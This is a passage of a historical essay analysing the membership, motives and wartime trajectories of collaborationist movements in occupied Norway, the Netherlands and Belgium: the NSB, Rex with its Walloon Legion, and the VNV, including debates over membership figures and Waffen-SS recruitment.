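The most committed members belonged to the NS Kamporganisasjon ("Combat Organisation"), which the party's central office created in 1934. It admitted only party officers and the most active members, each of whom swore a seven-point oath of allegiance to Quisling. It had about 4,000 members in 1945, fewer than one in ten of the party's adults. That was more than the entire party had in 1939, so many of these committed members must have joined NS after the invasion.

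Members who swore the oath did not always stay. Riksarkivet's *Medlemsprotokoll for NS Kamporganisasjon, medlem nr. 2901-5121*, a surviving ledger, covers 30 September 1941 to 20 April 1945, less than three weeks before the liberation. If the organisation numbered its members consecutively, at least 5,121 people had joined by then, and more than a thousand of them would have died, resigned or been expelled.

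## How large was the Dutch NSB, and why did so many Dutchmen enlist?

The Dutch National Socialist Movement (NSB) had over 75,000 members at its wartime peak. That was more than Nasjonal Samling ever had, but the Netherlands had about nine million people, so the NSB was little more than half as large relative to population. The Netherlands still supplied more Waffen-SS volunteers than any other country in occupied Western Europe. Most of these men did not belong to the NSB, so the party's size alone cannot explain why so many enlisted.

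### How the party grew

Anton Mussert and Cornelis van Geelkerken founded the NSB in December 1931. Mussert copied most of his manifesto from the German Nazi party's programme, but left out its statements on race and Jews and added complete freedom of religion, according to *Conceptions and Practices of International Fascism in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands* (Kunkeler and Hamre, 2022). This suited a country whose Catholics, Protestants and socialists lived largely in separate communities. In a separate study of the Dutch movement, Kunkeler describes its appeal as unity across class and church. The NSB won 7.94 per cent of the vote in the regional elections of 1935. Before the war it grew to more than 50,000 members, according to Boom, the publisher of a history of its early years by Robin te Slaa and Edwin Klijn.

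Belonging to the party had a price. The government barred civil servants from it in 1933, and from 1936 the Catholic Church refused the sacraments to Catholic members. By the time Germany invaded, the party had lost nearly half its following. NIOD gives these figures for the occupation:

| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| June 1940 | About 27,000 |
| Third quarter of 1941 | Over 75,000 |
| End of 1943 | Over 63,000 |
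| July 1944 | About 74,000 |

Another 10,000 members lived abroad, almost all of them in Germany.

The figures come from Loe De Jong's official history of the occupation, which relies for them mainly on a 1971 student thesis by J. F. Vos. About 23,000 people joined by the end of 1940, and membership rose by at least 25,000 more in the next nine months. Growth was steadier than in Norway, where most of the rush came in the last quarter of 1940. One reason may be that the Germans allowed other Dutch parties to exist until July 1941, whereas Terboven had banned the Norwegian ones in September 1940.

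Older members called the newcomers *meikevers* ("May bugs"), because they had appeared after May 1940, and complained to the party's disciplinary council when newcomers got senior posts. In mid-July 1941 Mussert ended direct admission, and applicants had to serve a trial period as sympathisers first. Membership peaked in the same quarter, but the rule probably did little to cause the decline that followed. More than 30,000 people still joined in 1942 and 1943, and only about 5,000 of them had been sympathisers.

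Many new members did not stay long. Between April 1940 and the end of 1943, almost 67,000 people joined and almost 24,000 resigned. Very few of those who resigned had been members before the invasion. De Jong thinks this was to be expected, since anyone who had put up with the hostility of the 1930s was unlikely to leave once Germany was in charge. About 12 per cent of the members who had quit before May 1940 rejoined, mostly from 1941 onwards, when they had seen how things were going.

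De Jong gives all these numbers with reservations. Headquarters kept tidy records, but the local branches that supplied the figures were often careless, and he suspects that the true totals were slightly lower. His figures are also inconsistent, since those for 1940, 1941 and 1942–43 imply that at least 78,000 people joined, while his total is almost 67,000. The overall trend is probably right, but the figures are too imprecise for a difference of a few thousand members to be meaningful.

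During its recovery in 1944, the party gained about 11,000 members in seven months, even though Germany was losing on every front and a party career had little future. Practical privileges may explain part of this growth. Members could keep the bicycles and radios that other people had to hand in, and they often received extra ration coupons, especially if they had a son at the front. These privileges became more valuable as the occupation grew harsher.

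According to NIOD, the party began to dissolve after the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944, so the July figure must include members who had stopped taking part. On 5 September, "Mad Tuesday", a rumour spread that Allied troops would liberate the Netherlands within hours. About 65,000 people from collaborators' families fled to Germany. That number includes spouses and children, so it does not show what share of the members left.

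### Who the members were

At least half the members lived in the western provinces of North and South Holland. De Jong gives the distribution by province for 31 December 1941, counting sympathisers as members. The last column is each province's share of the members divided by its share of the population.

| Province | Share of members | Share of population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Holland (with Amsterdam) | 31.3% | 18.9% | 1.7 |
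| Utrecht | 6.2% | 5.5% | 1.1 |
| South Holland | 24.4% | 24.2% | 1.0 |
| Limburg | 7.2% | 7.0% | 1.0 |
| Gelderland | 9.1% | 10.6% | 0.9 |
| Friesland | 2.2% | 4.8% | 0.5 |
| North Brabant | 4.9% | 11.9% | 0.4 |

Limburg was just as Catholic as North Brabant but had an average share of members, so it is hard to credit the Catholic bishops with North Brabant's low figure. The party was also spreading out from the west. North Brabant had accounted for only 2.3 per cent of the membership at the end of 1938, compared with 32.1 per cent for South Holland.

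The only thorough social study De Jong could find covers a single municipality, Winterswijk, near the German border. The sociologist G. A. Kooy found that more than 55 per cent of NSB members there were self-employed. Carpenters, butchers, bakers and café owners were especially common, while farmers, workers and salaried employees were under-represented. About nine in ten members had no ties to a church, and about half were born elsewhere. Relatively few were young.

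These people were not destitute, but many lacked the church and family ties that held a small Dutch town together. Winterswijk cannot represent the whole country. The party there was made up of small tradesmen, but its membership could have been quite different in the port of Rotterdam.

About a quarter of the members resigned between 1941 and 1945, and Kooy estimated that at most 65 per cent of the rest were convinced National Socialists. The others remained out of habit, and some may have forgotten that they were still members.

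### Careerists or believers?

De Jong and another historian, A. A. de Jonge, concluded between 1968 and 1975 that most wartime recruits were opportunists, many of them looking for a job. Later historians largely repeated this. In *De strijd om Amsterdam* (2009), Damsma and Schumacher tested this conclusion against the party's local newspaper, diaries, police records and the post-war case files of 45 Amsterdam members.

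They accept that membership had benefits. Besides the radios and ration coupons, members in uniform could sometimes go out after curfew, and some members took Jewish property. But the party also asked a lot of them. New members signed a pledge to shape their personal lives around National Socialism. In 1944 the Amsterdam district held 543 closed meetings, 66 public ones and 165 social evenings. Of the 45 members, at least 25 wore a party badge and at least 26 wore a uniform. One shoemaker joined because he thought a cautious link with the pro-German side might be useful. He refused to march or attend meetings, and his local leader pressed him so hard that he resigned within months.

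Some of the May bugs had also sympathised with the party for years. Civil servants and churchgoers had good reason not to join before the invasion, and several files describe people who had secretly worked for the NSB in the 1930s. Joining late did not show weak conviction in these people. Other newcomers became convinced of National Socialism because the German army had won so quickly.

The best evidence of members' commitment late in the war is the sale of the party weekly, *Volk en Vaderland*. Members sold it in the street, where people could see and insult them. In one part of Amsterdam, about 7 per cent of members went out to sell it in an average week in the summer of 1943. After a recruiting campaign that autumn, sales per member rose across the city and peaked in the spring of 1944.

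Sales are a much worse guide to what the buyers thought. Mussert took the paper's rising circulation as proof that his ideas were catching on, but when the party questioned over 2,000 people, mostly readers, in 1943, only about a third said they bought it out of sympathy. Others wanted to see how the NSB would explain away German defeats, or to note members' names and addresses for a reckoning after the war, and seven per cent wanted it as wrapping paper.

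Damsma and Schumacher conclude that most members had a mixture of motives, and that belief mattered more than earlier historians thought. Their evidence for this is good, but their sample probably overstates the role of belief. Investigators compiled the files to prosecute people, so members who only paid their dues are less likely to appear in detail. The party leadership also demanded more activity in Amsterdam, a contested city, than elsewhere. Kooy's 65 per cent may be closer to the average, even though it comes from one small town.

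Companionship was another reason to belong. The Amsterdam party had choirs, bands, bakers' associations, sewing and German classes, a weekly swimming hour for women and group holidays. In the winter of 1941–42 its women's organisation opened its house every evening to members who could not afford to heat their own. Boys met girls in the youth wing. Defendants rarely mentioned any of this in court, presumably because enjoyment did not excuse joining a treasonable party.

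### Members and their neighbours

De Jong described the NSB as a small and fiercely hated minority whose isolation was hard to bear. Damsma and Schumacher object that historians had inferred this social isolation from the party's political isolation, with little evidence about daily life. In Amsterdam they found that relations between NSB members and other people ranged from complete separation to ordinary friendship, sometimes within one person's life.

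One factory worker was the only NSB member in his family and at his workplace. His colleagues wrote notes threatening to hang him and threw a piece of iron at his head. His relatives kept seeing him, although some were hiding people from the Germans. He did not betray the Jews hidden in his brother-in-law's house, but he informed on the men who tormented him at work. A boy in the NSB's youth wing expected trouble when he went out in uniform but had none at school. His communist mother let him visit as long as he took the uniform off.

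Even a committed NSB member could stay on good terms with resistance members and Jews. The Amsterdam clergyman Ekering recruited for the party and gave the Hitler salute outside his church. After the war, a resistance member wrote that he had visited Ekering regularly, that Ekering had known about his illegal work, and that he had counted on Ekering's help if the Germans arrested him. A Jewish former pupil also wrote that Ekering had remained on good terms with her family.

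Letters like these come from people trying to get someone out of custody, so they are better evidence of the best relationships than of typical ones. The historian Helen Grevers found that about 30 per cent of collaborators received at least one letter of support from a non-member. That is too many for isolation to have been general, but about 70 per cent received none. De Haan and Romijn, in *Nieuwe geschiedschrijving van de collaboratie*, present this research as part of a wider challenge to the image of collaborators as deviants.

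The flight of September 1944 shows that such friendships offered limited protection. An NSB family might get on well with its neighbours and still expect a crowd to come for them once the Germans had gone. The resistance had already attacked NSB members in Amsterdam, and people broke their windows every week.

### Mussert against the SS

The most damaging quarrel inside the NSB was over whether there should be a Dutch nation. Mussert hoped to unite the Dutch-speaking peoples in a Greater Netherlands, known as *Dietsland*, which would keep its own place in a Europe under German leadership. Some members shared this aim, while others supported the SS's aim of absorbing the Netherlands into a Greater Germanic Reich.

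The SS had a base within the NSB. In September 1940 Mussert gave way to German pressure and set up a Dutch SS as a branch of the party. Its leader, Henk Feldmeijer, was loyal to Himmler. The Dutch SS was political rather than military, but it was a natural recruiting ground for the Waffen-SS. Meinoud Rost van Tonningen, the most prominent supporter of the SS line in the NSB, became Mussert's second deputy, but Mussert kept him from gaining any real power through that post.

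Mussert had much less control over the Germans, who paid for his party. From January 1941 Seyss-Inquart's administration gave the NSB 250,000 guilders a month out of Dutch taxes. This was about 90 per cent of its headquarters' income in 1941, when the average member contributed 12 cents a week. Headquarters passed on about half its money to affiliated organisations, including the Dutch SS, so Mussert was helping to fund his rivals. When he fell out with Seyss-Inquart or with Rauter, the SS and police leader, he sent Van Geelkerken to repair relations.

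Mussert never won the argument. In December 1942 Hitler allowed him the title "Leader of the Dutch People" but gave him no government.

The quarrel also affected the men who went to the front. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Mussert backed a Netherlands Legion with a retired Dutch general, Hendrik Seyffardt, as its figurehead. According to *Volunteer’s SS-Uniform* on the Dutch history website tweedewereldoorlog.nl, the recruits expected to fight under Dutch command and in Dutch uniform but ended up in the Waffen-SS.

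### Why so many enlisted

NIOD's *Waffen-SS (in numbers)* estimates that 22,000 to 25,000 Dutchmen served in the Waffen-SS and that 4,000 to 6,000 of them died or went missing. Dutchmen made up about half of its Germanic volunteers. DutchNews.nl (2019), citing NIOD, reports that they were the largest group of volunteers from any occupied territory. This holds for Western Europe, but Latvia supplied more men, many of whom Germany conscripted.

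Some popular accounts give a figure of about 60,000. Its origin is unclear, but it may reflect post-war exaggeration, the usual problems of counting rejected applicants and transferred men, or the inclusion of Dutchmen in other German services such as the navy and the Nazi motor corps. The casualties also give reason to doubt it. About a third of the Danes in the Waffen-SS died, and on NIOD's estimate the Dutch share was between 16 and 27 per cent. If there had been 60,000 volunteers, the share would be 10 per cent at most, which is surprisingly low for men who fought mainly on the Eastern Front. Some popular accounts, such as HistoryNet's, use NIOD's range for the number of volunteers instead.

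The Netherlands' larger population explains much of why it supplied more volunteers than Denmark and Norway, which each sent about 6,000 men. With nine million people, it would have sent about 14,000 at the Danish rate and about 18,000 at the Norwegian rate. Population therefore leaves about 4,000 to 11,000 Dutch volunteers unexplained.

The SS began accepting Dutchmen at the end of May 1940, a month after Himmler ordered a regiment of Danes and Norwegians, so an early start does not convincingly explain why so many Dutchmen enlisted. Only about 1,400 Dutchmen, roughly 6 per cent of the eventual total, went to Munich for training in this first phase. The campaign against the Soviet Union mattered more. The Anne Frank House's *Dutch volunteers in the Waffen-SS* describes a train that left The Hague in July 1941 with men of the Legion, who had painted swastikas on it and written "We're going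 to get Stalin" and "To the Jewish corner". But Germany raised legions in the other occupied countries at the same time, so this appeal was not unique to the Netherlands either.

Most of the volunteers were not NSB members. The same Dutch website puts the party's share at no more than 30 per cent. If that applies to the whole contingent, at most about 7,500 volunteers came from the NSB, roughly one in ten of its members, and at least 15,000 did not belong to the party. The proportion of members who enlisted was similar in Amsterdam. Kafka's *Josje Damsma*, a research group's description of a book by Damsma and Schumacher, gives the city 10,000 wartime members, of whom about 1,000 left for the Eastern Front.

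The rivalry between Mussert and the SS may have helped Dutch recruitment. Both sought recruits, the SS to gain a foothold in the country and Mussert to win credit with Hitler. A legion that looked Dutch could also attract men who would not have volunteered for the SS. But men who felt cheated were likely to discourage others when they wrote home. Norwegian volunteers had similar conflicts with the Germans, so it is doubtful that the rivalry explains the higher Dutch numbers.

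Home defence is a more promising explanation. In 1943 the SS created a territorial force, soon renamed Landstorm Nederland, for men who were supposed to serve inside the country. *As political soldiers we face Moscow’s hordes* (Van Roekel, 2021) treats it as one of the main Waffen-SS units for Dutchmen, alongside the Wiking division and the Legion. A man could therefore join the Waffen-SS without agreeing to fight in Russia. In the autumn of 1944 the Landstorm fought the Allied armies advancing from Belgium.

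In the spring of 1943, around the time they created the Landstorm, the Germans began calling up whole age groups of young Dutchmen for forced labour in Germany. Joining the Landstorm was a way to stay at home. Denmark had no compulsory labour service in Germany, so this could explain part of the gap between the two countries. It is difficult to say how large a part, because recruits who wanted to avoid a German factory had no reason to tell the SS. Far more young Dutchmen escaped the call-up by going into hiding, so those who chose a German uniform must at least have found it tolerable.

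## What was left of Rexism in occupied Belgium?

Rex lost more than two-thirds of its voters between 1936 and 1939. Under the occupation it also lost many of its remaining Catholics and Belgian patriots, as its leader, Léon Degrelle, moved closer to Nazi Germany. He could still offer the Germans soldiers, and the Walloon Legion took in 7,000 to 8,000 men between 1941 and 1945. Most Dutch volunteers had never belonged to the NSB, but the first Walloon volunteers came almost entirely from Rex. Recruiting for the front therefore weakened the party at home.

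### A Catholic protest vote

Degrelle started out as a Catholic activist. He ran a publishing house called Christus Rex ("Christ the King") and used its magazines to attack the leaders of the Catholic party from within. According to *Les origines du rexisme* (1967), he took his hostility to parliament and his devotion to the monarchy from the French royalist writer Charles Maurras. He broke with the Catholic party in 1935 and ran his own candidates in May 1936.

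Financial scandals had just discredited several leading politicians, and the Depression had hurt shopkeepers and small traders. Degrelle was young and a gifted speaker, and his followers waved brooms at rallies. In *Hitler's Belgian Partner*, a review of Martin Conway's standard study *Collaboration in Belgium*, the historian Robert Paxton calls Rex for a time the most successful pro-fascist party in Western Europe. Rex won 11.5 per cent of the national vote and 21 of 202 seats. It took 29 per cent in the rural province of Luxembourg but only about 9 per cent in industrial Hainaut, which was also French-speaking. Its programme vaguely combined moral renewal with authoritarian government, so many people probably voted for Rex to punish the other parties.

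Degrelle overestimated this support. In April 1937 he forced a by-election in Brussels and stood in it himself. All the other parties, including the Communists, backed the prime minister, Paul van Zeeland, a Catholic. Cardinal van Roey, the head of the Belgian Church, called Rex a danger to the country and the Church and told Catholics that even abstaining would be a sin, which made supporting Degrelle a matter of conscience for them. Degrelle won about a fifth of the vote. The result showed that he could not win against a united opposition, but not that his voters had already left him, since his share was well above Rex's national share the year before.

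Two years later Rex's vote had fallen from 271,481 to 83,047 and it kept only four seats. Paxton links the decline to the Church's public disapproval, and many voters did return to the Catholic party. Others went to the Liberals, which is harder to explain by the Church's influence. Degrelle had also taken money from Mussolini and met Hitler in 1936, and after the by-election he turned to open antisemitism and called for dictatorship. This shift probably drove away voters who had only wanted to clean up parliament.

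### Degrelle looks for a role

The Belgian authorities arrested Degrelle as a security risk when Germany invaded in May 1940 and handed him to the French, who held him until that summer. By the time he was free, the Germans had already begun working with other Belgians, according to *Léon Degrelle*, a short biography by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. He hoped to lead a collaborationist Belgian state, but the military administration saw little use for his party, which had only four seats.

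Degrelle responded by offering Germany more support. In late 1940 Rexists carried out several antisemitic attacks. On 1 January 1941 Degrelle declared full support for Germany, and soon afterwards he ended a public speech with "Heil Hitler!" for the first time. Conway's thesis, *The Rexist movement in Belgium, 1940-1944* (1989), finds that the declaration markedly reduced support for Rex without winning the German recognition Degrelle wanted. Many members resigned, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rexist Movement*.

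It is hard to say how many people left, because the wartime party's size is less well documented than its earlier vote. Its militia, the Formations de Combat, had around 4,000 members. The party as a whole must have been larger, since serving in a uniformed militia took much more commitment than paying dues, but it was still a small base for a movement that had won more than a quarter of a million votes five years earlier.

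Conway argues that opportunism alone does not explain Degrelle's collaboration. Rexists had already cut themselves off from the rest of political life before the war, which prepared them for isolation under the occupation. Most put their country first during the invasion, but afterwards they took its defeat as proof that they had been right to oppose parliamentary government. This made them readier to seek German help to replace it. Degrelle's vanity also mattered, since he believed that a leader succeeded by seizing every opportunity.

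Degrelle's offers to the Germans in this period suggest he would have accepted almost any role. The historian Eddy De Bruyne lists them in an article reprinted by the French history forum Le Monde en Guerre (2009). Degrelle proposed to raise volunteers to fight Britain, to "retake" the Belgian Congo and to keep order in Belgium. On 10 April 1941 he offered to enlist, as a private if necessary. Field Marshal Keitel, the head of the German high command, turned him down because he was not German.

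### How the Legion emptied the party

The Walloon Legion began with Degrelle's deputy, Fernand Rouleau, who offered the Germans a Rexist unit for the war against the Soviet Union while Degrelle was in Paris. The party newspaper announced the offer on 1 July 1941. Degrelle could hardly disown it without looking lukewarm, and he feared that Rouleau would use the unit to replace him. On 6 July he told the Brussels militia that he wished he were free and in his twenties so that he could go too.

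Degrelle wanted a single Belgian Legion, which might have helped him enter a future Belgian government. The VNV's decision to raise a Flemish legion made that impossible, and Berlin refused even to put a Belgian general in command of both legions. Germany used the language division to prepare to annex Belgium and left no room for a national collaborationist movement, according to *Bijdragen en Mededelingen betreffende de Geschiedenis der Nederlanden. Deel 118*. The name "Walloon Legion" was therefore partly tactical. Many of the Walloon Legion's men came from Brussels or thought of themselves simply as French-speaking Belgians.

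Rouleau hoped for 5,000 volunteers. In the first two days, 50 came forward in Brussels and 100 in Liège. On 11 July he told militia leaders that the party's future depended on reaching a respectable number. Recruiters lowered the minimum height from 1.68 to 1.65 metres and the minimum age from 19 to 17, and stopped asking for parental consent. Rouleau also ordered that every eligible member be questioned individually, if possible in front of witnesses, so that anyone who refused would have to justify himself in public. Rex later expelled or demoted some officials who would not go.

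Some of the resistance to enlistment came from the far right. Rouleau complained about veterans' associations and the Légion Nationale, an authoritarian movement that had remained anti-German. Their members were natural Rex supporters, but they regarded enlistment as treason. The Germans dissolved the Légion Nationale on 19 August and arrested 200 of its members a month later. Serving officers also held back, because they had sworn loyalty to the captive King Leopold. Rouleau claimed without evidence that the king approved of the Legion, but the palace had refused to help with recruitment.

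Degrelle then announced on 19 July that he would enlist himself, and he signed up three days later. By 23 July the number of volunteers had reached 911. De Bruyne thinks that Degrelle enlisted because he needed to rescue the campaign and outdo both Rouleau and the Flemish leaders. De Bruyne also thinks he may have hoped that the Germans would order him to stay in Belgium and give him a bigger role there, but they did neither.

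About 860 men left Brussels on 8 August. Rex claimed to have supplied nearly 90 per cent of them. The party had an interest in exaggerating this, but the German instructors also found themselves training political activists, many of whom had never held a rifle. The youngest was 15 and the oldest 55. Most of Rex's local leaders had felt obliged to follow Degrelle, so the party lost much of its organisation in a single day. He left Victor Matthys, the former editor of the party's newspaper, in charge.

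Degrelle told the departing men, "Having given everything, we shall then be able to take everything." Many had the more modest hope that Belgium would count as a victor in the new Europe, or believed that they were defending Christianity against Bolshevism. The recruiting terms had also made the risk look small by promising two weeks of training and a place behind the front line, with French-speaking Belgian officers. The men were angry when they had to put on German uniforms, but Degrelle persuaded them by explaining that Belgian uniforms looked too much like those of the Red Army.

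### The Legion at war

The Legion went to Ukraine in October 1941 with 19 officers and 850 men. Some accounts say almost a third of the volunteers had already gone home by then. That is hard to reconcile with De Bruyne's figures, since about 860 men had left Brussels in August and only about 30 more had joined them.

For the first few months the Legion mostly marched and guarded the rear, where some of its men took part in German crimes. *« Bourguignons » et « Grognards » lors de l'Opération Barbarossa* (Vermeersch, 2025), which compares the Legion with the French LVF, finds that a few Walloons spontaneously joined in a massacre of Jews at Novomoskovsk in November 1941. Legionaries also executed Soviet prisoners at Gromovaya Balka, where the unit fought its first major battle in February 1942. A Russian émigré serving in the Legion described in his diary how German military police shot civilians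 suspected of being partisans. One Walloon took part, while others watched and took photographs.

Combat and disease destroyed the original unit within months. After that, its numbers depended on how many replacements Degrelle could find.

| Date | Recruitment or strength | Men |
|---|---|---|
| August 1941 | First contingent | About 860 |
| First half of 1942 | Strength after the first battles | 150 |
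| From February 1942 | Second recruiting drive | 450 |
| November 1942 | Strength after the Caucasus campaign | 187 |
| From November 1942 | Third recruiting drive | 1,700 |
| November 1943 | Brigade sent to Ukraine | About 2,000 |
| February 1944 | Strength after the Cherkassy encirclement | 632 |
| October 1944 | Nominal division | Under 4,000 |
| End of February 1945 | Strength after fighting in Pomerania | 700 |

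The second recruitment drive drew heavily on the party's youth movement and its militia. The third raised far more men, but the party had few activists left to enlist. Thousands of Belgian soldiers were still in German prison camps and could get out by enlisting, yet only about 140 joined. Degrelle had sent the prisoners a circular falsely stating that service was compatible with their oath to the king.

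Together the three drives raised about 3,000 men. If the total of 7,000 to 8,000 is right, more than half the Legion's members must have joined in some other way, most of them probably from 1943 onwards. Any description of a typical Walloon volunteer has to account for these later men, who differed from the first. Vermeersch concludes that the first volunteers were mainly anticommunists, antisemites and patriots, while later ones more often wanted to escape poverty, compulsory labour or the police. Many of the later recruits were unemployed or from the urban working class.

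The total is also larger than the number who fought. The Legion never had more than about 2,000 men in the field at once, and some of the 122 men whose court judgments Cignarella studied in *L’expérience du front de l’Est à travers les correspondances des légionnaires wallons* never served on the Eastern Front. De Bruyne puts the dead at 1,337, between 17 and 19 per cent of everyone who enlisted. That rate is lower than the Danes' one in three, perhaps partly because so many Walloons joined late, and it gives little idea of what happened to the men who joined in 1941.

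Degrelle benefited from the Legion even when it was nearly wiped out. He had joined as a private, became an officer in 1942 and won several decorations. The Germans who had ignored Rex became interested in him. Horn (2022), in *Im übrigen scheinen mir aber politische Erwägungen für seine Schwenkung zur SS*, notes that people at the time saw fighting for Germany as more voluntary than political collaboration. Degrelle also fought to pursue political aims. By late 1942 he considered the Legion more useful than the party.

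### The "Germanic" Walloons

On 17 January 1943 Degrelle told a meeting of Rexists in Brussels that the Walloons were a Germanic people who had come to speak French. He gave up the idea of a united Belgium and wanted French-speaking Belgians to join a Germanic empire. This went against most of what Rex had stood for. Rex had been a Belgian nationalist party, and many of its volunteers had gone to Russia for their king and country.

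The speech of 1943 made public a change that Degrelle had been working towards for well over a year. He had called the Walloons "Germans of the French language" when the Legion left in August 1941, and a month later he asked a German agency for the same terms as SS volunteers. In late 1942 Himmler decided that Walloons were Germanic after all. Degrelle need not have believed in racial theory to want this change, since the SS was the one German organisation likely to give him real power.

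José Streel, the party's main thinker, and much of the old guard left after the speech. They had accepted the declaration of 1941 and the Legion, but not the end of Belgium. Their departure left Rex to people who either agreed with Degrelle or cared little about his programme.

On 1 June 1943 the Legion moved from the German army to the Waffen-SS and became an assault brigade. The SS cut its ties with Rex and closed the welfare organisations that the party had set up for soldiers' families. Rex had given up most of its activists to build the Legion and now had no control over it. Rex's militia had also sent so many men into German service that it had practically stopped functioning by the end of the year.

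The brigade's worst battle made Degrelle famous. In February 1944 Soviet forces surrounded the brigade and other German units near Cherkassy in Ukraine. The brigade lost about two-thirds of its men, including its commander, Lucien Lippert. German propaganda presented Degrelle as a model for collaborators everywhere. In April the survivors paraded through Brussels and Charleroi in armoured vehicles borrowed from other German units, mainly to attract recruits.

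### Assassinations and reprisals

The Germans gave the party more power even as it lost members. They appointed many Rexists as mayors and officials, especially after Degrelle had proved useful to them through the Legion. The party now ran a number of towns in southern Belgium, although it could no longer win elections. Holding office also made its members easier targets, because people knew who their mayor was and where he lived.

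The resistance attacked Rex's headquarters in March 1942, when new recruits for the Legion were due to parade through Brussels. A bomb on one of the main boulevards wounded ten spectators. Attacks on individual Rexists followed, and fear spread through the movement. Conway argues that this fear, together with Degrelle's courting of the SS, made the party steadily more extreme. In his account, Rex was by 1944 a besieged group on the margins of society that relied increasingly on violence.

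The two causes seem to have worked at different times. Rexists were already attacking Jews in 1940, and Degrelle had declared his support for Hitler more than a year before the bombing in Brussels, so the resistance did not push the party into Nazism. But its attacks help explain why the remaining members turned to murder. Moderates had several chances to leave before 1943. Those who stayed, or joined after that, could expect no mercy from the resistance and little protection from the retreating German army.

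The worst reprisal came in August 1944, as Allied troops advanced across France. After resisters killed a Rexist official and his family near Charleroi, Rexist paramilitaries murdered 27 civilians over the next day in and around the suburb of Courcelles. Within three weeks the Allies had reached Brussels, and many Rexists had fled to Germany with their families.

Degrelle drafted some of the refugees into his brigade and added Belgians from a Nazi transport corps and a few French and Spanish volunteers. The SS renamed the brigade a division. It fought in Pomerania in February 1945 and was soon down to 700 men. On 30 March, Degrelle, Matthys and another Rexist leader, Louis Collard, met in Germany and dissolved the party. Degrelle escaped to Spain, where he lived until 1994. Belgium executed Matthys, Collard and 25 other Rexists on 10 November 1947.

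## Why did Flemish nationalists collaborate, and how many were they?

The main Flemish party, the VNV, had been hostile to the Belgian state since its foundation in 1933, so it had no Belgian patriotism to give up, as Degrelle did to win over the SS. It hoped that a German victory would bring Flemish self-rule, which gave it a reason to collaborate that did not depend on Hitler's ideas and a following that purely fascist parties lacked. When Germany invaded, the VNV had about 25,000 members, ten times as many as Nasjonal Samling had in 1939. By 1944, Germany had not granted Flanders self-rule, and the VNV had lost at least half its wartime following.

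### A grievance older than Nazism

Most Belgians spoke Dutch, but in the nineteenth century the country's government, courts, army and universities worked mainly in French. The Flemish Movement began as a campaign for language rights within Belgium. The First World War turned part of the movement against the state. At the front, Flemish soldiers who resented their French-speaking officers formed a secret Front Movement. In occupied Belgium, a small minority known as "activists" accepted German help, including a Dutch-language university at Ghent. Belgian courts punished them after the war.

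In *Greep naar de macht*, his history of the VNV, De Wever (1994) writes that Flemings remember the Front Movement, more than activism, as the origin of Flemish nationalism, and warns that persistent myths surround the movement. Annual pilgrimages to a memorial tower on the river Yser kept the memory of "Flemish suffering" alive, which let nationalists present men who had died fighting Germany as victims of Belgium.

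None of this made an alliance with Hitler inevitable. *Het Vlaams Nationaal Verbond (VNV)* quotes a 1936 speech in parliament warning that Flemings could forget about self-rule if a foreign power overran Belgium, and a promise by Flemish nationalists to form a living rampart if Hitler tried to set foot in the country. These statements show what the party wanted voters to hear. De Wever distinguishes its official foreign policy from a secret one that its leader, Staf De Clercq, pursued before the war.

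On 14 May 1940, four days after the invasion, the Flemish nationalists in parliament met. According to post-war testimony, everyone present, including De Clercq, agreed on "no second activism". *Collaboratie*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the Flemish Movement, notes that the next day the breakthrough at Sedan put a German victory in sight. On 3 June De Clercq met the heads of the new military administration and placed his party, with "30,000 male members", at their disposal.

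Several things made this reversal easier. The Belgian authorities had arrested thousands of suspects during the invasion, including VNV members, and deported some of them to France. That summer most Belgians expected Germany to dominate Europe for a long time. Germany had already decided to release Flemish prisoners of war when, on 14 July, Hitler instructed the military administration to favour the Flemings in every possible way and to grant the Walloons nothing. But the instruction, as *Greep naar de macht* quotes it, left the future of the Belgian state undecided.

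### Counting the VNV and DeVlag

De Wever has collected the surviving membership figures for the VNV, which vary greatly in quality.

| Date | VNV members | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 1939 | 22,506 | Party statistics |
| March 1941 | 50,000 | Party speech |
| Early 1942 | 41,293 | Records of the party weekly |
| April 1943 | 60,000–70,000 | The SD, the SS intelligence service |
| July 1943 | 45,816 | Branch-by-branch count by DeVlag |
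| April 1944 | 11,386 | Internal party document |

The pre-war total includes 8,714 people who kept their membership secret. De Wever found a further 3,699 "supporting members", possibly donors, and thinks 25,000 is an acceptable estimate of membership on the eve of the war. He is less sure about the earlier growth. De Clercq told his senior officials in October 1937 that the party had 10,000 paying members, but the party's accounts imply nearly 17,000 that year if those accounts include secret members.

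Propaganda figures were much higher. In December 1941 the leadership gave the Germans a document that put membership at 85,000, or 92,000 in the German translation. De Clercq claimed over 100,000 the following June. De Wever considers the figure of 41,293 reliable because it comes from a working document that compared sales of the party weekly with membership in each district.

The count of July 1943 is also useful, because DeVlag wanted its rival, the VNV, to look small. It suggests that the VNV had lost few members in the months after Stalingrad. De Wever nevertheless doubts its precision. DeVlag's leader, Jef van de Wiele, who had reason to exaggerate, claimed 40,502 members for his own organisation that month, and the two figures may have served to show that DeVlag was nearly as strong. Adding the two totals would also count some people twice, since people could belong to both organisations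 until the VNV forbade it. The VNV's last leader, Hendrik Elias, wrote after the war that the party lost 5 per cent of its members because of this ban.

Flanders without Brussels had about 4.2 million people, so the VNV's membership in early 1942 was about 1 per cent of the population, a slightly larger share than the Dutch NSB reached at its peak. The difference was greater in the spring of 1940, before the occupation made membership useful, when the VNV was about twice as large as the NSB relative to population. Unlike the NSB, the VNV paid for most of its own activities. De Wever finds that German money reached it only indirectly, through its press, its youth movement and its paramilitary work, although its leaders had asked for more.

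Long-standing sympathisers now joined the party for the first time. Others joined because it seemed able to give them jobs. In February 1941 De Clercq ordered every member to recruit at least one more person that month, starting with their own families. The women's and youth organisations, which had been insignificant before the war, together had about 10,000 members by May. De Wever suspects that some relatives joined because the family's politics had cut them off from other people.

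Even so, most people who shared the party's national aims never joined it during the occupation. It had won about 200,000 votes at the last pre-war election and claimed the support of Flemish cultural associations. By 1942 some members had begun to leave. An August list of 1,197 Brussels members liable for a party levy included 185 who had resigned and 28 whom the party had expelled.

The April 1944 figure may include only members who had paid that year's dues. Even if half the remaining members had not yet paid, the VNV would have lost about half its membership in nine months, while Nasjonal Samling stayed almost intact until 1945. De Wever describes what was left as a rump of people who could no longer escape their collaboration. In late 1943, 478 mayors and 715 aldermen were VNV members, and many other members had signed contracts with German formations.

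### Self-rule or annexation

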